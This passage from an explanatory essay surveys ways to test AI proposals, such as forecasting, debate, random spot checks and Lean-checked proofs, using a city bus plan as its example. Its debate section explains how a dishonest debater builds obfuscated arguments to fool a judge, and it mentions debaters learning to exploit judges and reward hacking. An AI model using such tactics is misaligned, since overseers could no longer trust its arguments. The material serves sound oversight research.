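*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares expert reviews of research ideas, some written by AI and some by people, with reviews of the projects that followed. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work, and they missed weaknesses that reviewers of the finished projects found by looking at the results and the design of the experiments. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the people who carried out the ideas changed only details of the experiments, about three per project, so the weaknesses lay mainly in the ideas. This suggests that experts don't foresee problems merely by evaluating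 a written proposal. But nobody asked the reviewers for forecasts, and no group read the proposals without their supporting arguments.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small study of formal planning problems, people judged AI-written plans more accurately when the AI explained them, though their trust hardly changed. A reader can work through such a plan step by step because fixed rules determine what each action does, whereas bus riders don't follow fixed rules. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people helped an AI plan and carry out everyday tasks. Their involvement helped correct flawed plans but did not significantly improve how well their trust matched the outcomes.

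An AI can also give a sensible reason for an action but fail to foresee its effects. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives the example of a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke. The wind then blows loose papers into a spill and spreads it. The reason for opening the window was correct, but someone who knew only that reason would not have forecast the mess.

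A separate forecast can supply what the AI's reason leaves out. In *Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (2026), AI agents working on their own solved 10 and 12 of the same 21 tasks in two runs. They solved 16 and 21 when a separate forecasting model showed them the likely results of their proposals before they acted. The study tested AI agents rather than people, and the forecasts did not come from explanations. Still, the result suggests that the bus planner would benefit from a simulation that includes uneven gaps and riders who give up, whatever the AI has written about its plan.

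### A forecast sheet for the bus plan

In this invented example, the planner forecasts four outcomes for the new network's first six months. The last two columns give the Brier score for each forecast.

| Outcome | Forecast without explanation | Forecast with explanation | What happened | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait on trunk lines is under four minutes | 50% | 90% | No | 0.25 | 0.81 |
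| Average recorded trip is 35 minutes or less | 30% | 80% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| At least half the riders of the nine routes stop taking the bus | 50% | 30% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Riders make at least 80% of the timed connections | 50% | 70% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The explanation made the planner's forecasts worse on average. It greatly improved the forecast for recorded trip time, which fell because the long trips disappeared. If the auditor had asked only about that figure, the explanation would have looked excellent. Four outcomes are far too few to judge an explanation, but the separate rows already show where the planner misunderstands the network.

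The choice of outcomes therefore matters as much as the scoring. The auditor should include effects on people whom the explanation doesn't mention, and outcomes that would differ if the plan worked for a reason other than the stated one. Like the hint test, this method detects only problems that someone thought of.

### When the results come late

The city needs to decide before it has six months of results. To avoid some of the delay, the auditor can use *backtesting*, in which the planner forecasts the results of old network changes whose records they haven't seen. The auditor could use other cities' trunk lines to test forecasts of passenger waiting times. But old cases test what the planner learned from the explanation, not whether this plan will succeed, and a planner with years in the field may remember the results.

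Early outcomes are another partial substitute. Waits on the trunk lines will be clear within weeks, while riders may take months to buy a car or change jobs. A forecast sheet covering only the first month would miss the loss of riders for the same reason the AI's explanation does.

If fuel prices jump in the meantime, more people may take the bus, and the planner's forecast of falling ridership will look wrong even though they understood the plan. A better test is to forecast the difference in ridership between the changed lines and similar lines that the city left alone. Fuel prices will affect both, so the difference better reflects the plan's effect.

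Results also exist only for plans that the city carries out. If the planner refuses every plan they expect to fail, the records will contain mainly forecasts of success, and an auditor can't tell from them whether the refusals were right. Forecasts about the AI avoid this problem because anyone with access can run the AI on any input. The investigations by Karvonen and colleagues, each with 5 to 15 edits, cost about one or two dollars in AI usage fees.

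### Easy cases and prior knowledge

A forecaster can often score well by solving the problem themselves and assuming that the AI will do the same. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, measured this effect. They had AI models forecast how a smaller program would classify texts, for instance by a person's profession. Half of the texts were ones the program got wrong, so a forecaster who always gave the correct answer would have matched it 50% of the time.

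Given only a task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the program's behaviour, the forecasters correctly predicted its output more than 70% of the time on several sets of texts. They must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes. Explanations raised their accuracy only slightly, most clearly where the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The forecasters were fairly small models, and larger ones might make better use of explanations.

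Hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with numbers, the highest-scoring explanation of its kind revealed which number stood for which name but contained nothing about how the program worked.

They recommend including many cases where the program makes mistakes, choosing tasks that forecasters can't easily solve, and adding a deliberately empty explanation for comparison. The first recommendation is especially important for an overseer, because someone who always predicts that the AI will be right will miss every mistake that oversight is meant to catch.

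### Rare exceptions

An explanation can hold in nearly every case and fail in the one that matters. If it fails in one case in a hundred, a random sample of 40 cases has about a 33% chance of containing an exception. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 cases. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

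The auditor can look for exceptions by choosing cases near the limits of the explanation, such as a trunk line that crosses a level crossing or a week with a football match. Accuracy on these cases will be lower than in ordinary use, and a combined average would hide the difference, so the auditor should score them separately. A planner with a Brier score of 0.10 on ordinary days and 0.40 on disrupted ones may have learned the AI's rule without learning when it applies.

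### Forecasting well without understanding

A system can forecast an AI's behaviour accurately without explaining it. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained models to read one reasoning trace and forecast how likely the AI was to give the same answer again and how much the answer depended on each part of the question. These forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same traces as ordinary text, and they used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecasts got worse when the researchers removed the trace, so the trace contained useful information that neither of the larger models extracted by reading it.

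Such a forecaster could help an office decide which answers to check more closely. But it outputs a number, so an overseer who relies on it understands the AI no better than before. Similarly, a planner who has seen the AI withdraw outlying routes twenty times may predict the twenty-first withdrawal from experience alone.

Knowing a habit of the AI's is enough to forecast its decisions while conditions stay the same. When Levy and colleagues moved a forecaster to a new kind of problem, they trained it on that kind for up to 600 more steps. A planner who has only learned a habit would likewise need new examples after the city changed its fares or the developer updated the model. To test whether the planner has learned more than that, the auditor should include cases that break the familiar pattern, such as an outlying route with short trips, and ask for the forecast before anyone has seen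 how the AI handles them.

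## Testing the claim itself: opposing arguments, small checks and machine-checked proof

An overseer can predict an AI's next decision without knowing whether its current proposal is sound, or may face an argument that nobody in the office can reconstruct. In either case, they can still test the claim by having another AI argue against it, checking small parts of it at random, or having a computer check a proof of it.

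### Consultancy and debate

In a *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer and a judge questions it before deciding. In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposing answer. The planner's usual exchanges with the AI resemble a consultancy, because the AI that wrote the bus plan also answers questions about it. That AI has little reason to mention the riders who may give up, but an AI assigned to argue against the plan has a reason to. Unlike a two-sided explanation, a debate also lets each side answer the other.

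Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Later experiments gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they lacked.

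The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues covers 507 human judgments in five experiments. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

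In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In the consultancy experiment, a single copy of the model defended a statement that was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. Accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, although judges became more confident.

The percentages imply only 92 judges in the debate experiment and 80 in the consultancy experiment. The debate group also started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its gain may be a return to chance level. With 92 judges, the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 67%, and the two groups' final accuracies do not differ significantly.

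Adding two of the other experiments gives better evidence. In both, judges also answered the same question before and after a debate, and discussed it only after their second answer. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so debate seems to have helped, but not by much. Judges who are right 58.6% of the time choose the true statement 1.4 times as often as the false one. People who read the reasoning trace in the exam experiment had the same likelihood ratio, though the questions were different.

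Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. In the experiments that Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident. Combining several people's votes also helped, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). An office that uses debates should therefore collect its judges' verdicts before they talk to each other.

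### AI judges and the value of a single critique

Debate helped AI judges less in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it could add little to their accuracy.

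Adding more copies of one model did not help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined debate as a source of training rewards. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second AI, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge also assessed solutions without the critic.

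The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising a combined score for recognizing right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points and lowering the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. This pattern is useful for training, because approving a wrong answer reinforces whatever produced it.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarized the objections instead of testing them. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot fully separate the effects of these two conditions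 from those of the models' general ability.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the bus plan, this suggests asking a different AI for one critique and checking its objections against the records. If the critic objects that riders of the nine routes will stop taking the bus, the planner can look up how far each rider lives from the next stop.

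These experiments measured the quality of the judge's verdicts, not the effects of training models on them. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of such training. In one, debate led to less *reward hacking* (earning reward without doing what the developers wanted) than a standard method. In the other, training made models better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

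AIs can also try to settle a disagreement between themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AIs that had given different answers looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker AI judge was right 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But when the two AIs agree, the judge nearly always goes along with them, so the result depends mostly on the AIs. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the AIs reason honestly, but an overseer often needs to find out whether they do.

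### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate depends on the honest debater being able to show the judge where the other side's argument fails. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by using what they call an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with only a few false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false.

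Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. In a slightly adapted version, the dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these statements must be false, but identifying which one would go a long way towards factoring the number, so the honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere.

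The judge can't simply side with whoever says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. Checking a few steps at random would probably miss the mistake. Barnes and Christiano admit that in the RSA case the honest side could probably explain to the judge why the mistake is so hard to find. They found no way for the honest side to do this for the physics questions.

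They also describe how to build such an argument. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports their answer, then defends it in the same way with further claims. After many rounds, the argument contains enough false claims to support almost anything, but each claim sounds like something an honest person might say.

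Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough that random checking would find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. The argument for the bus plan is short, so a critic should be able to point to the half-the-gap rule. A plan that depends on thousands of linked forecasts would be harder to attack.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a reply. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then disputes one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the RSA example, the estimator could give each half of the argument a probability of 50%, which is too low to support the conclusion. To win by disputing one of these estimates,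 the prover would have to identify which half contains the factor, which it can't do either.

The guarantee assumes stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Some sound arguments fail this condition, such as a long proof that any single mistake would invalidate. So although the new protocol makes it harder to win with an obfuscated argument, an honest AI may still be unable to establish some true claims. The guarantee is also a mathematical result about idealized debaters, so it does not show how well people would judge such debates.

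### Small checks with a known chance of catching an error

In an ordinary debate, the judge doesn't know how likely they are to catch a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a form of review in which this chance can be calculated. Their example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. The organizer reviews it as follows:

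1. Fix the claim and the records to check it against, such as when each speaker and room is available.
2. Before questioning the AI, list every requirement that the claim implies, for instance that Lee's two sessions do not overlap.
3. Draw one requirement at random and ask the AI for the relevant entries.
4. Compare the entries with the original records. Reject the claim if they don't match or the requirement fails.
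5. If the check passes, add to the evidence for the claim and draw again. Accept once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and reject if time runs out first.

The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/*p*, where *p* is the highest chance that a false claim would pass that check. To keep the false acceptance rate at or below 5%, the organizer sets the threshold at 1/0.05, or 20.

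This works because the evidence for a false claim doesn't grow on average. It is multiplied by 1/*p* with probability at most *p*, and otherwise drops to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The AI's skill at arguing makes no difference, because the AI cannot influence which requirement the organizer draws.

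However, the number of checks needed can be large. Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and violates one. Each random draw misses the conflict 19 times in 20, so the chance that *n* draws all miss it is:

chance of missing the conflict = (19/20)ⁿ

The chance of missing the conflict falls below 5% only after 59 draws, because the organizer will often draw the same requirement again. Checking each of the 20 requirements once takes about a third as many checks and is certain to find the conflict.

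If a schedule violates only one requirement, finding the violation with 95% probability takes about three random draws per requirement on the list. Zhang and colleagues' schedule has 100 requirements, and they calculate that it would take 332 draws if the organizer carries out 90% of the checks correctly. Random checks are more useful when a false claim would violate many requirements. If a schedule violated five of 20 requirements, 11 draws would be enough.

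### A random test that works quickly

Some claims have a much better test. Suppose an AI multiplies two square tables of numbers (matrices), *A* and *B*, and claims that the product is *C*. A reviewer can test this without redoing the multiplication by using a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. They write down a column *t* of random zeros and ones, calculate *A*(*Bt*) and *Ct*, and check whether the two are equal.

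For example, take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The true product has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the AI gives the last number as 21. There are four possible columns *t*:

| *t* | *A*(*Bt*) | *Ct* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | Fail |

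The test catches this error half the time, and it catches a wrong product of any size at least half the time. Suppose a number in the third column of *C* is wrong. If the reviewer switches only the third entry of *t* from 0 to 1, the difference between the two results changes by the size of the error, so it can be zero for at most one of the two settings.

Each passed test doubles the evidence, so after five it is 32, above the threshold of 20. The chance that a wrong product passes all five tests is at most 1/32, or about 3%. For matrices with 20 rows and columns, five tests take 11,700 multiplications and additions, compared with 15,600 for computing the full product. With 1,000 rows and columns, the tests take about 1/67 of the work.

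The matrix test needs few rounds because each result combines many numbers, so a single error affects at least half of the possible tests, while a conflict in the schedule affects only one check in 20. A reviewer should therefore look for a test in which a single error affects many of the possible checks before relying on spot checks.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

These calculations assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, and every mistake makes a correct answer look wrong, a true claim passes all five checks only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Mistakes can also let errors through, raising a wrong product's chance of passing one matrix test from 50% to as much as 52.5%, and of passing all five from 3.1% to as much as 4.0%.

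Zhang and colleagues have the reviewer reject a claim at the first failed check. The reviewer could instead repeat any failed check and reject the claim only if the check fails again. The table shows the worst case for this reviewer under both rules. It assumes that a false schedule violates one of 20 requirements, and that a mistake on the first check does not make a mistake on the repeat more likely.

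| Procedure | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | False claims accepted, with repeats | True claims accepted, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 schedule requirements, once each | 5% | 36% | 10% | 95% |
| 59 random schedule requirements | 6% | 5% | 7% | 86% |
| Five matrix tests | 4% | 77% | 5% | 99% |

Repeating failed checks rescues most true claims that would otherwise be wrongly rejected, and lets through only a few more false ones. It won't help if the reviewer misreads the records the same way both times, so a second person should repeat the check if possible. Even without repeats, passing five matrix tests has a likelihood ratio of at least 19, far above any measured for explanations.

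Nobody has tested how reliably people carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues used only AI models, and the AI reviewers questioned the answers freely instead of drawing random checks. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 66.9% of another model's right answers and 14.9% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 25.0% of right answers and 32.1% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.8. Questioning an AI without a fixed procedure can work well on one set of questions and fail on another.

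The planner could use small checks on the bus timetable, one per shift, to test whether every driver gets the legally required breaks. But no list of requirements would guarantee that riders keep taking the bus. The checks cover only the listed requirements, so a second person should look for missing ones before the review begins.

### Dividing an argument among many judges

Another approach splits an argument into steps and has a different person judge each one. The research organization Ought (2020) tested this method, called *factored evaluation*, on claims about film reviews. Someone who had read the review made a claim that was clearly true or false and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. Another reader added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, and the researchers accepted the claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

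The 49 arguments had about four steps each. With the best settings for combining the judgments, which Ought chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 10. With two other plausible settings, the ratio was about 1.6. Judges often gave the same step very different ratings, so the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings.

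Missing evidence was again the hardest fault to notice. In the cases Ought examined, it played a part in eight of the nine false claims that got through. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The judges saw quotations from a review that called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but other parts of the review showed they were adults. No short quotation was enough to refute the claim, and the judges couldn't see the whole review.

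Breaking a review into small steps is therefore not enough to make it reliable. In the schedule review, anyone can compare two times, and the list covers everything the claim implies. Ought's judges, by contrast, had to interpret language out of context, and nobody knew how likely they were to catch an error.

### Machine-checked proof

For a mathematical claim, the overseer can ask for a proof in Lean. The author writes each definition and inference precisely enough for a small program, called the *kernel*, to verify that every step follows from earlier ones. The kernel rejects any invalid step, even one that would convince a reader.

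The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. It says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was a four-page note but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument had run to more than 250,000 pages. On 21 November, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof.

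Torres reports that their checks corresponded to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

None of these questions requires anyone to follow the argument. The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but on 25 November the proof still lacked a complete human explanation, as Radar Digital reported in *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). This is the reverse of explanation-based endorsement, in which the overseer follows the argument but can't be sure that the claim is true. A shorter version, which Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer, has about 76,000 lines, or some 1,500 pages at 50 lines to a page.

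Around the time of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. People could read this one, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Checking what the computer proved

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended claim. For the Riemann hypothesis, this takes little work because a mathematician can read Mathlib's version in a minute. It states that every point where the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless the point is a negative even number or 1.

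The exception for the point 1 shows what to look for. The zeta function is undefined there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The exception keeps this arbitrary value from affecting the hypothesis.

The reader also has to trust the definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presents the formal statement together with a large body of theory about such functions, including a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes. If the definitions were badly wrong, proofs of familiar theorems like this one would probably have failed. The statement also existed before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have worded it to make this proof succeed.

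A certificate also covers only the statement that was checked. Alpöge's code proves both the Riemann hypothesis and a more general one, but the next day's endorsement was only for the former, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Other checks later confirmed the general result.

The wording mattered more for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down in finite time, along with a version checked in Lean. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the result covers fluids driven by an outside force, while "the Navier–Stokes problem" usually means the case without one. When they wrote, independent reviewers still had to check that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

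A proof in Lean would help the bus planner less, because the doubtful parts of the plan would be assumptions in the theorem statement. Lean could verify that the average wait is half the gap between buses when the gaps are equal, but not that the city's buses will keep them equal.

The planner might also ask for a proof that the average trip will take at most 34 minutes. An average is the total time divided by the number of trips. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so a network with no riders would meet the target with an average trip of zero minutes. To rule this out, the statement to be proved would have to include a minimum number of today's riders who still travel. The city should write that statement before the AI looks for a proof, and someone who knows the riders should read it.

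## Choosing and combining tests for a given decision

Every test has gaps, including machine-checked proof, so the overseer has to choose tests based on which faults would do the most harm. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a plan of this size.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the explanation | Contradictions and slips on the page | Omissions, false premises the reader shares, misreported reasons | Minutes | Any overseer |
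| Hint test | Influences that the explanation leaves out | Influences nobody thought to vary; faults in the plan | Dozens of AI runs | Anyone who can rerun the request |
| Step-removal test | Written reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on | Steps the AI uses but can replace; faults in the plan | Hundreds or thousands of AI runs | Someone who can edit the full chain of thought |
| Rederivation | Gaps and unsupported premises | Mistakes the rebuilder shares; a badly chosen claim | Hours or days of skilled work | Someone who knows the subject |
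| Forecasting the AI's decisions | Stated rules that the AI doesn't follow | Bad rules that it does follow; rare exceptions | Dozens of runs and forecasts | An auditor with access to the AI |
| Forecasting the plan's results | False beliefs about its effects | Outcomes nobody listed | Days with old cases, months with new ones | An auditor with past records |
| Critique by another AI | Specific errors the overseer can confirm | Flaws the critic can't locate or also believes | Minutes, plus time to check the objections | Anyone with a second AI and the records |
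| Small random checks | Breaches of listed requirements | Requirements missing from the list | A few checks to several hundred | Anyone with the records |
| Machine-checked proof | Invalid steps | False assumptions; a statement that means something else | Days or more | A specialist who can read the formal statement |
| Limited trial | Failure to deliver the promised result | Slow effects and effects nobody measures | Weeks, plus any harm done | Someone with authority over the service |

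Access to the model's chain of thought limits the step-removal test most. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's service can return a raw chain of thought, OpenAI's returns only summaries, and Google's programming interface returns only a signed code. But Palod and colleagues write that Anthropic's users also see what appears to be a summary. An office should therefore check what its own service returns before planning this test.

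### An order of use for three kinds of decision

How sure the overseer needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Compared with keeping the present network, a sound plan brings some gain and an unsound one some loss. Approval is worthwhile on average if:

chance that the plan is sound > loss ÷ (loss + gain)

The overseer needs at least a 25% chance of success if the loss would be a third of the gain, and at least 95% if the loss would be 19 times the gain.

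*A reversible choice with quick results.* Suppose the city can run one trunk line at six-minute gaps for a month and then go back. An 80% chance that the plan is sound is more than enough, and the trial will soon provide better evidence than any explanation. The planner should:

1. Ask another AI for one critique, mainly to find harms that the planned measurements would miss.
2. Write down a forecast and the result that would end the trial.
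3. Run the trial, with someone other than the AI collecting the data.

Rederivation can wait until the results differ from the forecast.

*An irreversible choice.* Now suppose the plan includes selling the depot that serves the nine routes. The planner should:

1. State the claim so that it covers everyone who travels today.
2. Get a critique, check its objections against the records, and make small checks on the timetable.
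3. Forecast the results of past network changes.
4. Have a colleague who hasn't seen the explanation rebuild the argument.
5. Run the hint test if part of the plan remains uncheckable.
6. Try the reversible parts, and sell the depot last.

*Approval as a training reward over many items.* Nobody can rebuild 50,000 arguments, so the developers have to test a sample and watch for patterns:

1. Score correctness directly wherever a reliable measure exists.
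2. Draw a random sample of the other items for full testing, and seed known errors among them.
3. Run hint tests on the sample, because the reward strengthens the AI's real reasons.
4. Look for faults that the wrongly approved items have in common.
5. Repeat the measurements after each round of training, with at least one test that played no part in the reward.

A few scattered mistakes in the rewards may do little damage, but rewarding a few hundred plans that all ignore lost riders could teach the AI to ignore lost riders too.

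### Combining three tests on the bus plan

Suppose the planner starts out 80% confident that the plan is sound, or odds of 4 to 1. Each test the plan passes multiplies the odds by that test's likelihood ratio. The rates for following the explanation, 75% and 54%, are borrowed from the results for reasoning traces in the exam experiment. The rates for the other two tests are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for plans like this.

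| Test passed | Sound plans that pass | Unsound plans that pass | Odds after passing | Chance that the plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 4.0 | 80% |
| Following the explanation | 75% | 54% | 5.6 | 85% |
| Prediction test | 80% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 22 | 96% |
| Rederivation | 70% (assumed) | 35% (assumed) | 44 | 98% |

The prediction test does most of the work. Following the explanation adds five percentage points and would not by itself justify selling the depot.

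Only 42% of sound plans (0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70) would pass all three tests. If 800 of 1,000 plans are sound, the city would approve 336 sound plans and about 8 unsound ones. It would refuse the other 464 sound plans, so about 71% of the plans it refused would have worked.

The city can reject fewer sound plans by judging each plan on its odds of being sound instead of requiring it to pass every test. Failing the rederivation test multiplies those odds by 30/65, so a plan that passed the first two tests but failed this one still has a 91% chance of being sound. That is too low for selling the depot but enough for a decision that needs 90%. If the city approved every plan that reached 90%, including those that the planner couldn't follow but that passed the other two tests, it would approve 592 sound plans and 28 unsound ones.

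The order of the tests doesn't change the final odds, but it changes the average testing time if the city stops at the first failure. Suppose the prediction test takes ten hours and rederivation takes twenty. For a plan whose explanation the planner has followed, testing takes about 24 hours on average if the prediction test comes first, and about 26 if rederivation comes first.

### When the tests fail together

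Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if passing one test doesn't make an unsound plan more likely to pass the next. The bus plan could easily break this condition. Its explanation leaves out the riders who may give up. If the planner also leaves them off the forecast sheet and out of the claim to rebuild, the plan would pass all three tests because of the same omission.

Suppose a fifth of unsound plans have a fault like this and pass each test as often as sound plans do, while the overall pass rates stay the same. About 18 unsound plans in 1,000 then pass all three tests, instead of 8, and the chance that an approved plan is sound is 95%. Rederivation raises that chance only slightly, from 94.5% to 95.0%, and causes another 144 sound plans to be refused.

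Using several AI systems as testers doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation *r* between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × *r*)

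The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. People disagree on some of the items too, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

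Other studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so better models may not be more independent testers.

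In forecasting, too, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

An office gains more from testers who start from different material. One person could work from arrival records, another could interview riders on the nine routes, and a third could look up what happened when another city withdrew such routes. To find out how independent the tests are, the auditor should run the same seeded errors through all of them and count how many errors every test misses. The auditor should use that count instead of multiplying the tests' separate miss rates.

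### The objection that understanding costs too much

The 464 refused plans illustrate a larger objection, that overseers who require understanding may lose out to those who don't. An office that requires it gives up every plan that works for reasons no overseer can grasp, while a competitor that trains its AI on results will use such plans.

When Christiano and several commenters debated informed oversight online, one commenter asked why the overseer can't give a low rating to any action whose rationale they don't understand. That would limit the AI to the overseer's level, but the developers could raise that level later through amplification.

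Christiano replied with the example of an action that has good consequences in practice, but for reasons that are quite hard to discover. An overseer who follows the commenter's rule can never take that action. Amplification may not help until the AI is much more capable, and by then there will be better actions that work for even more complicated reasons. If a model trained on past data can predict good consequences that the overseer can't, refusing to use its predictions makes the AI less competitive.

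The commenter then asked why the overseer couldn't see that the action works and approve it on that basis. Christiano answered that accepting the argument "well it worked, didn't it?" brings back the original danger, because the AI may know that the action looked good but wasn't. Letting the overseer study the AI's training data wouldn't necessarily help either, because the overseer might not learn as much from it as the AI did.

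Christiano also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" is a clear rule. Every action has some consequences that people understand and many that they don't, so an overseer can't sort actions into understood and not understood. The planner, for example, may understand the effect on waiting times and know nothing about the effect on shops near the interchanges.

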